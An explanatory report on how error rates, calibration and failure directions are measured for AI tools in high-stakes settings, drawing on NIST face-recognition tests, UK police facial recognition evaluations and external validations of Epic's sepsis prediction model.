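# Measuring error rates and failure directions of general-purpose AI in high-stakes tasks

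## What an error rate is, and why general-purpose models make it harder to measure

An error rate is the share of a system's outputs that are wrong when checked against the truth or the best available substitute. Engineers and statisticians have long measured error rates for narrow decision tools, which take one kind of input and give one kind of output. For example, a face matcher compares two photographs and returns a score, and a clinical risk score turns a patient's record into a probability. General-purpose AI models accept open-ended requests and give open-ended answers across many tasks. People now use them for triage advice, legal research and military targeting, but comparable error rates for these uses are often missing.

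*A Tale of Two Errors*, from NIST, the US standards institute that tests biometric software, describes how error rates are measured for a face matcher. The software turns each image into a mathematical template, compares two templates and returns a similarity score. Any score above a chosen threshold counts as a match. NIST's testers run the software on millions of real images and separate the scores for pairs that show the same person from the scores for pairs that show different people. The false match rate is the share of different-person pairs that score above the threshold, and the false non-match rate is the share of same-person pairs that score below it.

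A manufacturer can build a measured error rate into the product's scores. In Aware's *Comparison Scores*, the documentation for one commercial face matcher, a score of 4 corresponds to a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 and a score of 6 to 1 in a million. A customer who can accept one false match in 10,000 comparisons sets the threshold at 4. A search of a gallery of a million strangers should produce about one score of 6 or more by chance. The company does not promise a rate of missed matches, because that rate depends on the quality of the customer's images.

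If someone asks a general-purpose model to assess a patient's symptoms or a description of a possible military target, it returns several paragraphs. Some of the statements in them may be right and others wrong, and asking again may produce different paragraphs. There is no threshold to set and no table that lists the false match rate.

### The basic measures

When a question has a yes or no answer, the thing looked for is either present or absent, and the tool either raises an alert or does not, so there are four possible outcomes.

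| | Really present | Really absent |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | True positive (TP) | False positive (FP) |
| No alert | False negative (FN) | True negative (TN) |

"Really" has to come from somewhere. The answer, later outcome or expert judgement that settles it is the reference standard. Four proportions then follow from the table:

- Sensitivity = TP / (TP + FN), the share of present cases that set off an alert.
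- Specificity = TN / (TN + FP), the share of absent cases that set off none.
- Positive predictive value = TP / (TP + FP), the share of alerts that are right.
- Negative predictive value = TN / (TN + FN), the share of all-clears that are right.

Moving a test's threshold to raise its sensitivity lowers its specificity. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* (Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with 2,162 men who had a prostate biopsy. The test divided the level of a prostate protein in the blood by the volume of the gland, and the biopsy served as the reference standard. At a threshold of 0.08, the test flagged 489 of the 499 men with significant cancer, a sensitivity of 98%, but also 1,400 of the 1,663 men without it, a specificity of only 16%. Raising the threshold to 0.15 gave a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 57%, while lowering it to 0.05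 gave 99.6% and 3%. A sensitivity quoted without the specificity at the same threshold is therefore of very little use to a buyer, since flagging everybody gives a sensitivity of 100%.

Predictive values also depend on the base rate, which is the share of cases in which the thing being tested for is actually present. For example, a tool with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% might be used on 10,000 cases.

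| | Base rate 1% | Base rate 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Cases really present | 100 | 1,000 |
| True alerts | 90 | 900 |
| Missed cases | 10 | 100 |
| Cases really absent | 9,900 | 9,000 |
| False alerts | 495 | 450 |
| Positive predictive value | 90 / 585, about 15% | 900 / 1,350, about 67% |

The general formula, with p for the base rate, is

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)).

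At a base rate of 1%, a nurse should expect more than five in six alerts to be false, but at 10%, two in three alerts from the same tool are right. People easily get this wrong. *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* (2026) describes the usual mistake, in which a reader sees in a test manual that about 86% of men with prostate cancer test positive and concludes that a man who tests positive almost certainly has cancer.

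Accuracy, the share of all cases that the tool classifies correctly, hides this problem. At a base rate of 1%, the tool above is right in 94.95% of cases. A tool that never raised an alert would be useless, yet it would be right in 99% of cases.

Many narrow tools give a probability and leave the threshold to the user. These probabilities can be judged on discrimination and calibration. Discrimination is how well the tool ranks cases with the condition above cases without it. It is usually measured by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen case with the condition scores higher than a randomly chosen case without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Of the patients to whom a tool gives a 20% risk, about 20% should turn out to have the disease. A tool can do well on one measure and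 badly on the other. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) examined a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Its AUC on 894 women was good, at 0.91, but 23% more of the tumours were malignant than its probabilities implied. As they point out, dividing every probability by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, but a surgeon who relied on the new probabilities would never recommend the larger operation.

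Two systems with the same accuracy can fail in opposite directions, one towards misses and the other towards false alarms. A system that gives advice may tend towards omission (failing to recommend a needed action) or commission (recommending a harmful one). In any of these systems, errors may also fall more heavily on one group of people. These tendencies are the system's failure direction, and an overall error rate does not reveal them. For example, *Generative Models, Humans, Predictive Models* (Mallari, Adebayo and colleagues, 2024) found that three language models of that year over-predicted reoffending, although the best of them came close to an established risk score in accuracy.

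### When the cases change

These figures describe the cases they were measured on. If the cases a system handles in use differ from those, the difference is called a distribution shift. Statisticians write X for the inputs and Y for the thing to predict. *dashi* (2026), which presents a software library for finding distribution shifts in health data, classifies the shifts by what has changed.

- The inputs change, P(X). *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model that learned from daytime images and then has to work at night.
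- The base rate changes, P(Y). A disease classifier developed when the disease was rare goes into use during an outbreak, an example from *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025).
- The relation between input and outcome changes, P(Y|X). Certain hazy patches on a chest X-ray might once have pointed to bacterial pneumonia; after 2020, as *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) notes, the right label for the same patches might be COVID-19.

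A change in the base rate alone is the mildest of these. If sick and healthy patients each look the same as before, sensitivity and specificity at a given threshold stay the same, and anyone who knows the new base rate can calculate the new predictive value from the formula above. But the base rate seldom changes alone. *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* cites a rule for diagnosing deep vein thrombosis that researchers had developed on patients in secondary care. Its sensitivity and specificity were both lower in primary care, presumably because family doctors see a different mix of patients and not just fewer clots. When the inputs or their meaning have changed, someone usually has to collect new cases from the new setting and check them against a reference standard.

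### What makes a tool measurable

The face matcher and the risk score lend themselves to this treatment because of five properties:

1. Fixed input. Every case arrives in the same form, so testers can draw a sample that resembles the cases in use.
2. Fixed output. Every answer is a score or a label, and two testers will read it the same way.
3. A score with a threshold. The user can trade misses against false alarms and know the price.
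4. A reference standard. For each test case there is an answer, outcome or judgement to score the output against.
5. A frozen version. The tool in use is the tool that the testers examined.

These make a tool measurable. They do not make it good, and they do not guarantee that anybody has measured it.

Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, trace most of this difficulty to how developers build the two kinds of system. The developer of a narrow tool starts with a task and a set of examples with known outcomes, and holds some of the examples back for testing. The test has a clear target and a limited scope, and another team can repeat it. The developer of a general-purpose model trains it on a much broader objective, such as predicting the next word of a text. Because the model wasn't built for a particular task, evaluators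 test general abilities like reasoning instead, and Wang and colleagues consider the link between such abilities and performance on a specific real task "often quite tenuous".

Medical regulators have run into the same difficulty. In August 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which it describes as neither draft nor final guidance. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that the agency doubts methods developed for "software with bounded inputs and fixed outputs" will suit generative devices. Those methods rely on running a representative sample of inputs and outputs, but the range of both may be too large to sample this way, for example when patients can type whatever they like.

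Open-ended answers also make the reference standard less reliable. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that a language model can produce any string of text and that there is rarely a single correct one. A human or machine grader therefore has to read each answer and decide whether it is wrong, and the grader can also make mistakes. The measured error rate then reflects both the model's errors and the grader's.

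A general-purpose model that writes advice also has no threshold to adjust, because by default it does not attach a score to its advice. A hospital can instruct the model to err on the side of caution, but nobody knows how many misses that instruction removes, or how many false alarms it adds, until someone tests the model with and without it. With the face matcher, by contrast, the customer can read the false match rate off a table.

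General-purpose models also make error rates harder to measure because their outputs vary and the models themselves change. The FDA noted in 2024 that generative products may give different outputs for the same input, so running each question once gives only a sample of the model's behaviour. It also noted that these products often rely on models "meant to change rapidly and often". New versions commonly arrive every few months, and a company that sells a medical product may have little insight into a model that another company supplies. Changes to the instructions around the model matter too. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists changes to both prompts and models among the ways such devices evolve. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) concludes that evidence of reliability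 covers only the exact configuration tested, and that after a change to the model, the prompt or a connected tool, the developer should retest whatever the change affects.

A developer can recover part of what is lost by fixing the version and the prompt, limiting the model to one question about one kind of record, and requiring a yes or a no. The model then comes close to being a narrow tool, and testers can fill in the two-by-two table. Similarly, the FDA's paper proposes that evaluators examine the finished product as users will encounter it, rather than the underlying model by itself. The agency's outside advisers had earlier said, according to the FDA's record of their discussion, that the right measures depend on the intended use and would generally include sensitivity and specificity for a diagnostic device. But the resulting figures apply only to the setup that was tested. Wang and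 colleagues stress that the same model can behave quite differently under another prompt or after further training, even on what seems to be the same task. Pan and colleagues would require any claim of reliability to state what counts as a failure, the conditions of use, and the evidence, all of which are missing from an error rate reported for "the model" with no specified use.

### Errors of unequal cost

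Suppose two systems each get 100 of 1,000 cases wrong, an error rate of 10%. The first produces 90 false alarms and 10 misses, and the second produces 10 false alarms and 90 misses. If a false alarm does one unit of harm and a miss does nine, the first system's errors do 90 + 9 × 10 = 180 units of harm and the second's do 10 + 9 × 90 = 820.

Where the weights come from is a question about the use. When a phone fails to recognise its owner, NIST observes, the owner types a password; when a search of crime-scene fingerprints fails in the same way, detectives may miss a culprit who is already in the database. For a tool that gives probabilities, choosing a threshold amounts to choosing the weights. Van Calster and colleagues spell this out for the ovarian tumour model. A surgeon who performs the larger operation whenever the probability of cancer reaches 10% accepts up to nine unnecessary operations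 for each necessary one. They recommend reporting a measure that includes this exchange rate, such as net benefit:

net benefit = TP / n − (FP / n) × t / (1 − t),

where n is the number of patients and t the threshold. At 10% the model produced 414 true and 164 false positives among the 894 women, a net benefit of 0.44. Giving everyone the larger operation would have scored 0.43. By this measure an AUC of 0.91 bought a rather small improvement, at least among patients of whom nearly half had cancer. The weights themselves are open to dispute. Clinicians from different countries put the reasonable threshold anywhere from 5% to 40%, which is to say from 19 unnecessary operations per necessary one down to one and a half.

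Severity weighting counts each error in proportion to the harm it could do. A narrow tool often needs only two weights, one for misses and one for false alarms. Open-ended advice needs a longer scale, because a single answer can contain a misspelt drug name or a tenfold overdose, and a grader who marks both simply as errors discards most of what a doctor would want to know. Pan and colleagues express risk as the probability of a failure multiplied by its expected severity, and they warn that for AI systems that act on their own, most failures are harmless but a few are catastrophic. A modest test can easily miss those few. If one answer in 1,000 is disastrous, a test of 300 independent answers has about a 74% chance of containing none. Severity also depends on how the answer is used, so the FDA's proposed risk scheme considers both how serious the consequences are and how far the software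 goes from informing someone towards acting by itself.

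## Tests of face matching on fixed image sets

Face matchers have all five properties that make a tool measurable, and NIST alone has tested hundreds of them. It runs every product on the same photographs, which it keeps private so that developers cannot tune their products to them.

### Comparing two faces and searching a database

In one-to-one matching the software compares two photographs, for example a traveller's face and the picture in the passport. Testers report the false match rate and the false non-match rate at a given threshold. In one-to-many matching the software compares one photograph, the probe, with a whole database, the gallery, and returns a list of candidates. Testers then count errors per search and not per comparison:

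- The true positive identification rate (TPIR) is the share of searches for people who are in the database that return the right person.
- The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the share of searches for people who are not in the database that return anybody above the threshold.

A search that returns ten wrong people counts as one false positive, just like a search that returns one.

Many police searches use no threshold. The software returns a fixed number of the most similar faces, perhaps 50, whoever is in the probe. If that person is not in the database, every candidate is wrong. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) points out that the false positive identification rate (FPIR) is then 100% by construction, and that the outcome depends on how well a human reviewer sorts the list.

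### One threshold, many groups

A system's owner usually picks a threshold to reach a target FPIR, for instance to limit how many candidates people must review. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) warns that similarity scores are not probabilities and that their scale varies by developer and often by version. It also notes that a system normally uses one threshold for everybody because it cannot adjust its settings to the person in the picture.

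NIST fixes one threshold per algorithm and calculates each group's error rates at that threshold. According to Grother and colleagues, most academic studies instead compare misses at a fixed false positive rate. This hides the differences in false positives that a real system would produce.

NIST's *FRTE Demographics* sets each algorithm's threshold to give an overall false match rate of 3 in 100,000. That rate is measured on pairs of different people who share a sex, an age group and a region of birth. Grother and colleagues cite a US government study in which pairs matched on age, sex and race produced false matches about 100 times as often as random pairs. A vendor that tested on random pairs could therefore truthfully publish a far lower rate for the same product.

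The best algorithms are now very accurate on good photographs. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* summarises NIST's results up to March 2026. At a threshold that allows one false match in a million comparisons of police mugshots, the leading algorithm missed about one true match in 500. In searches of 1.6 million mugshots, the best algorithm returned a false candidate about once in 300 searches and missed about one true match in 2,000. Errors have roughly halved every two years over several decades.

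NIST summarises the differences between groups with several ratios, including the worst group's error rate divided by the best group's, and the worst group's rate divided by the geometric mean of all the groups' rates. If three groups have false match rates of 1 in 10,000, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, the worst rate is 100 times the best. The geometric mean, which is the cube root of the product of the three rates, is 1 in 1,000, so the worst rate is 10 times the geometric mean. The worst rate is only 2.7 times the ordinary average of 0.37%, because the worst group contributes most of that average.

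False match rates differ widely between demographic groups. The top algorithm of March 2025 had a false match rate 358 times as high for West African women over 65 as for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The rate was about 1 in 50 for the women and about 1 in 15,000 for the men. Among the ten best algorithms, the rate averaged about 23 times as high for West Africans as for Eastern Europeans, and 4.6 times as high for women as for men.

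False non-match rates vary much less between demographic groups than false match rates. In July 2022, Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias* reported ratios of the worst group's error rate to the geometric mean across groups. These ranged from about 6 to over 300 for false matches, but almost all were between 1 and 2 for false non-matches. Grother and colleagues found the same pattern in 2019, with false positive rates often varying between groups by factors of 10 to over 100 and false negative rates by factors below 3.

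The most extreme ratios are unreliable. A narrow group such as West African women over 65 has fewer photographs, so its error rate is a noisy estimate, and dividing it by another noisy estimate adds more noise. Labeling mistakes also count as matching errors. If a visa office files one person under two names, a correct match is recorded as a false one. The chief scientist of a leading face recognition company told the Federation that it sees differences between racial groups of about 1.5 times in practice. This is one company's claim, whereas NIST's test is public, but NIST has to use country of birth as an imperfect proxy for race.

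An evaluator could give a general-purpose model the same test by showing it pairs of photographs and asking whether both show the same person. The error rates would hold only for the setup tested, and the test would take many questions. NIST uses over a billion pairs to measure false matches. That is practical for software that compares two short lists of numbers, but it would take far more computation for a model that writes out an answer each time.

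### Why the two errors have different causes

A false negative happens when two photographs of the same person look too different. The usual causes are poor photography, ageing and injury. Poor photography can also make false negative rates differ between groups. NIST's examples are lighting that underexposes dark skin and a camera that nobody adjusts for very tall or very short people, so that it photographs their faces at an angle. Better cameras and lighting reduce these errors. In the 2019 tests, false negatives on high-quality application photographs were so rare that differences between groups were hard to measure.

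A false positive happens when an algorithm gives images of two different people a similarity score above the threshold, and this occurs even with high-quality photos. An algorithm trained on few faces from some group may not learn the features that distinguish members of that group, which raises the similarity scores between them. One piece of evidence is that several algorithms from China had low false positive rates on East Asian faces, where most other algorithms had high ones. Reducing these errors requires different training or a higher threshold rather than a better camera. NIST recommends setting the threshold based on the group with the highest false positive rate.

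Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, shows that very small images, such as a face only 32 pixels by 24, can produce high similarity scores between photos of different people. False matches also rise as a head turns away from the camera. Poor images may therefore cause false positives as well as false negatives, though how much they add to false positives depends on the algorithm.

### How errors grow with the size of the database

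A false match rate of one in a million sounds negligible, but a search makes a great many comparisons. If the chance of a false match in one comparison is FMR, the chance of avoiding one is 1 − FMR. The chance of avoiding one in N independent comparisons is (1 − FMR)^N, so the chance of at least one false match is

FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N.

With a false match rate of one in a million, this gives:

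| Photographs in the database | Searches with at least one false match |
|---|---|
| 1,800 | 0.18% |
| 18,000 | 1.8% |
| 180,000 | 16% |
| 1.6 million | 80% |
| 19 million | over 99.99% |

When the false positive identification rate (FPIR) is small, it is close to N × FMR, where N is the number of photographs in the database and FMR is the false match rate. A database ten times as large therefore produces about ten times as many false positives. To hold the FPIR at 1% in a database of 19 million photographs, an algorithm would need an FMR of about 1 in 1.9 billion.

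The false positive identification rate (FPIR) depends on the composition of the database as well as its size. NIST gives a toy example of a database with 20,000 women and 80,000 men. The false match rate is 1 in 100,000 between women, 1 in 10 million between men, and zero between the sexes. Multiplying each rate by the number of people of that sex in the database gives an FPIR of about 20% for women and 0.8% for men. If the police searched for 1,000 women and 1,000 men who were not in the database, they would expect about 200 false positives among the women and 8 among the men, although women make up only a fifth of the database.

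NIST warns that some algorithms do not follow this formula, which assumes that a search consists of N separate comparisons. Some products adjust each score based on all the other scores in the gallery, and some index the gallery and never compare the probe with most of it. Their false positive rate may hardly rise as the gallery grows. Grother and colleagues found several such algorithms in 2019, and they could not detect a difference in false positives between groups for some of the search algorithms they tested, including Idemia's. The best result on 1.6 million mugshots was one false positive in about 300 searches, which would require a false match rate of about 1 in 500 million if the formula held. Testers therefore need to run large searches to learn how such a product performs in them.

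### The UK Police National Database

British police forces search about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database around 25,000 times a month. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested the Cognitec algorithm they use. The laboratory used custody-style portraits, officers' smartphone pictures, ordinary camera pictures and selfies of 401 volunteers, who came from agencies for actors and extras and from the police cadets. The reference database consisted of about 180,000 real custody images, with roughly 30,000 from each of six groups (Asian, Black and White women and men). The laboratory ran 3,513 searches with a true match in the database and 3,914 without one.

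With no threshold, the right person came first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. Thresholds produced the usual trade-off:

| Threshold | Misses per 1,000 searches with a true match present | False positives per 1,000 searches without one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 2 | 326 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 131 |
| 0.80 | 10 | 27 |
| 0.85 | 26 | 2 |
| 0.90 | 81 | 0 |

The failure direction changes with the threshold. At a threshold of 0.9, there were no false positives in any group, but the algorithm found 98% of Asian subjects, 91% of White subjects and 87% of Black subjects. At 0.8, it found about 99% of every group, but false positive rates differed, at 0.04% for White subjects, 4.0% for Asian subjects and 5.5% for Black subjects. Almost all the false positives for Black subjects came from searches for women, whose rate was 9.9%, compared with 0.4% for Black men. At 0.7, 72% of searches for Black women who were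 not in the image set returned a match, compared with 8% for White men.

These rates are based on few people. The 9.9% comes from 60 women and has a standard error of 2.6 percentage points. The 0.04% for White subjects has a standard error as large as the figure itself, as would happen if one person had caused all the false positives. It is clear which groups the errors fall on, but the ratio between the rates for Black and White subjects could easily have been half or twice as large.

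In this kind of search, the error harms someone in the database, not the unknown person in the probe. The wrong candidates mostly belong to the same group as the probe, so who is listed depends heavily on whom the police search for. At a threshold of 0.7, with equal numbers of probes from each group, Black women made up 37% of the top false candidates and White men 4%. When the laboratory reweighted the probes to match arrest figures, Black women made up 9% and White men 29%.

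The Home Office conceded in its *Summary* (2025) that the algorithm was more likely to wrongly return people from some groups "in a limited set of circumstances". It also said that a search at the setting police use finds a true match over 99% of the time. In the laboratory's table, that rate suggests a threshold of about 0.8 or lower, where false positive rates differ widely between groups. The police had also not upgraded the algorithm since 2021. At the pace of improvement NIST reported, newer algorithms would have made about three quarters fewer errors by late 2025, when the laboratory's report came out.

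Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that police chiefs had known about the problem for over a year, having received the laboratory's findings in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council raised the threshold, and the share of searches that produced a potential match fell from 56% to 14%. The council reversed the decision a month later, after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads.

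Those two percentages combine right and wrong leads. On the laboratory's pictures, raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.9 would remove 8 percentage points of true matches and 33 points of false positives, so most of the lost leads would have been wrong. But police probe images come from CCTV, phones and doorbells. True matches are likely to score lower on those images too, so the higher threshold may have discarded many good leads. The police would have had to follow up a sample of the discarded candidates to find out.

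The Home Office has bought a replacement algorithm from Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports its results on the same photographs. Every true match scored at least 3981 and no false candidate scored above 3051, so any threshold between those scores gave a TPIR of 100% and an FPIR of 0% for every group. Differences between groups reappeared outside that range. At a threshold strict enough to lower the TPIR to 95%, the algorithm found 95.3% of Black men but 90.2% of Black women.

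A perfect score partly means that the test has become too easy. Even if the searches were independent, finding no false positives in 3,914 of them would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 1 in 1,300. They were not all independent, because they came from only 401 people. The laboratory also used the same pictures to find the safe range of thresholds and to report the result. In a database about 100 times as large, some stranger may well score above 3051.

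The Home Office planned an operational trial of the new algorithm for early 2026. The police reissued their guidance on checking candidates by eye, and ministers asked the police inspectorate to examine how forces use the system.

### False alerts per face and per alert

Live facial recognition compares passers-by with a watchlist and alerts nearby officers to a possible match. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) used video from five police deployments in London and Cardiff in 2022, during which the same 401 volunteers had walked past the cameras about ten times each. At a threshold of 55, Corsight's software recognised them on 89% of passes. With a watchlist of 180,000, it produced seven false alerts, a rate of 0.17%. The laboratory divided this rate by ten to estimate the rate for a more realistic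 watchlist of 18,000, about 1 in 5,700 faces. This assumes that errors grow in proportion to the size of the watchlist, as the formula above implies, but for some algorithms they do not.

The laboratory judged the software equitable at this threshold because the differences between groups were not statistically significant. However, there were only seven false alerts, all from three people, so a significant difference was very unlikely. At a threshold of 50, there were 21 false alerts from ten people. The false alert rate was 2.67% for Black women and zero for White subjects, a statistically significant difference. The laboratory classed that setting as not equitable for a watchlist of 18,000 because it expected the false alert rate for Black women to exceed the police guideline of one per 1,000 faces.

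Even when the false alert rate per face is low, a large share of alerts can be wrong. About 24,000 people passed the cameras in Oxford Street on one day. At one false alert per 5,700 faces, they would cause about four false alerts. If ten people in the crowd were on the watchlist, the software would find about nine of them, and roughly a third of all alerts would be false. If only one were, about four in five alerts would be false.

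The Metropolitan Police's false alert rates for 2024–25 look low, whether measured against faces scanned or against alerts. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, reports that 2,067 of 2,077 alerts were true and gives the false positive rate as 0.0003%. That rate is the ten false alerts as a share of all faces scanned, which implies a little over three million faces. As a share of alerts, the rate is 0.5%, about 1,600 times as high, and this is the rate that matters to an officer deciding whether to stop somebody. Neither rate includes wanted people who walked past without an alert, because nobody knows how many there were.

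### What the image sets leave out

The volunteers' pictures were sharp, with the whole face visible and about 200 pixels between the eyes. When an officer-style picture came out blurred, the photographer took another. NIST's 2019 study likewise used no images from the internet or from surveillance video. Testers usually have to use good pictures because there are no large collections of bad ones with known identities. The Federation of American Scientists reports that when the best algorithm for mugshot searches had to match pictures from a self-service kiosk with visa photographs, misses rose from about 1 in 500 to about 1 in 30. Street cameras produce much worse pictures than kiosks. NIST accepts that its pictures are cleaner than many in real use, but says that bad pictures are not needed to reveal the differences in false positives between groups. That is a fair defence of the group comparisons,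 but the tests do not measure the error rate for CCTV images.

Database size is easier to test. NIST now runs searches against 12 million identities, and IDEMIA Public Security (2026) says it ranked first in them. This makes it more plausible that the new British algorithm will work well on 19 million photographs, but a ranking does not give an error rate, and the probe images in that test were mugshots.

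The laboratory also expressly excluded human review from the British tests. Police rules require a trained operator and then an investigator to check each candidate. Grother points out that the false alarm rate of the whole process depends on both the software and the reviewer. Software is now far better than people at comparing unfamiliar faces, so a reviewer may be unable to correct the software's errors on hard cases.

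Some of these errors have led to wrongful arrests. The Federation of American Scientists counts at least nine documented cases in the United States by March 2026, mostly of Black people. Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail for an assault after a search on a grainy picture of a hooded, partly hidden face. Police held Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for 11 hours over a carjacking, although the footage showed that the suspect was not pregnant. Police in Tennessee arrested a grandmother for bank fraud in North Dakota, a state she had never visited, and she lost her home during nearly six months in jail. In Britain, POST links facial recognition to the wrongful arrest of an Asian man in January 2026.

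In several of these cases the police ignored evidence that should have cleared the suspect, so a better algorithm would have been only part of the remedy. The nine cases also do not give an error rate, because they are only the ones that came to light, and there is no count of how many searches American police ran or how many people they questioned and released.

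## Checking risk scores against what later happened

Testers of a face matcher know from the start which photographs show the same person. A risk score predicts something that has not happened yet, such as a patient becoming dangerously ill or a former prisoner committing another crime, so its testers have to wait. Outcome validation, which checks scores against later events, has five steps:

1. Choose a cohort: everyone who would have received a score at a given place over a given period.
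2. Collect each person's score, using only information that existed when the score would have appeared.
3. Define the outcome and the length of follow-up, for example any arrest within three years.
4. Wait, or start with a cohort from long enough ago, and look up who had the outcome.
5. Compare scores with outcomes. The AUC measures discrimination. To check calibration, testers sort people into bands of predicted risk and compare each band's prediction with the share who had the outcome. To check for differences between groups, they compare people who have the same score. If one group has the outcome less often than another at the same score, the tool overpredicts that group's risk relative to the other's.

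All of this involves choices, and tests of a widely used hospital tool show how much they can matter.

### The Epic sepsis model at Michigan

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Early treatment saves lives, but doctors often struggle to recognise the condition as it develops. Epic Systems, which supplies record software to many American hospitals, therefore built a model that uses a patient's record to calculate a risk score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

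Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the first version on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital in 2018 and 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them. The hospital counted a score of 6 or more as an alert, which was within Epic's recommended range. The model raised alerts in 6,971 stays and missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases. The rest of the two-by-two table follows by subtraction:

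| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

Sensitivity was 843 / 2,552, or 33%, and the positive predictive value was 843 / 6,971, or 12%. A nurse who answered every alert would have seen about eight patients for each one with sepsis. The absence of an alert was weak evidence against sepsis, since 5.4% of patients without one had sepsis, compared with 6.6% of all patients.

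Even the 843 correct alerts overstate the benefit, because all but 183 of those patients received antibiotics in time anyway. Counting false alerts, there were about 38 alerts for each patient whose treatment an alert might have sped up.

### How the definition of sepsis changes the result

Epic's sepsis prediction tool had an AUC of 0.63 at Michigan, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes much of the gap to how Epic defined sepsis. Epic had counted a patient as having sepsis if the hospital billed for it, although billing practices differ between hospitals and departments. It had also dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model developed this way learns to predict which patients doctors will diagnose and when, but does not learn to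 find patients whom doctors miss. Karandeep Singh, who led the Michigan work, considered Epic's definition imprecise and not the one that matters to patients, though he did not call the company's analysis wrong.

Which scores are counted matters just as much. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) examined the same model on 77,582 stays at the same hospital and changed only the cut-off time for counting scores.

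| Scores counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Scores before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores before any sign that doctors suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

An AUC of 0.47 is no better than guessing. The model used antibiotic orders as an input, so part of its apparent accuracy came from doctors who already suspected sepsis. Researchers call this label leakage. The last row may somewhat understate the model's accuracy, however, because Kamran and colleagues used each patient's highest score before the cut-off. Patients with sepsis often reached the cut-off within hours, whereas many of the others had days of scores, which made a high maximum more likely.

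Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested the effect of the definition alone more cleanly by applying three standard definitions to the same patients. They ran the second version of Epic's model, which the Mass General Brigham hospitals in Massachusetts had trained on their own records, on 198,494 visits to those hospitals. The AUC was 0.94 under Medicare's definition for judging hospital quality (2,366 cases), 0.89 under Sepsis-3, the consensus definition that most researchers use (5,832 cases), and 0.85 under the definition that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses for surveillance (3,881 cases). Alerts, however, were right most often under Sepsis-3, at about 11%, partly because it counts the most patients as having sepsis.

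The choice of cohort also affects the AUC. Two thirds of the Massachusetts visits were by people who went home from the emergency department, and hardly any of them had sepsis. Including them raises the AUC because they are easy to rank below seriously ill patients. Among patients admitted to hospital, the AUC under Sepsis-3 was 0.75, compared with 0.89 for all visits. The 2021 Michigan study covered only hospital stays, so the difference between its AUC of 0.63 and the 0.89 does not measure the improvement from one version to the next.

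### Moving a model between hospitals

Checking risk scores against patient outcomes at several hospitals can measure distribution shift directly. Researchers at Northwell Health, a New York hospital group, pooled 22 outside tests of Epic's tools in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026). The tests covered 2.3 million patients at 34 sites. According to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, the average AUC was 0.65 for predicting sepsis, 0.70 for unplanned readmission and 0.79 for sudden deterioration. The averages were consistently below Epic's own figures.

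Epic replied that most of the tests concerned first-generation models. That is a reasonable objection to using 0.65 as a figure for the current product, but more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first sepsis model in August 2025. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that published AUCs for that model range from 0.47 to 0.83. The lowest is the Michigan figure for scores before treatment. A pooled average therefore mixes differences between hospitals with differences in definitions and cut-off times.

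The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* avoids much of this problem by comparing nine hospitals within one network, using more than 800,000 patient visits between 2020 and 2022. The first model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. A difference in the base rate alone would not have changed the AUC. The more likely explanation is that very sick patients show many of the signs of sepsis whether or not they have it, which makes it harder for the model to distinguish those who do from those who don't.

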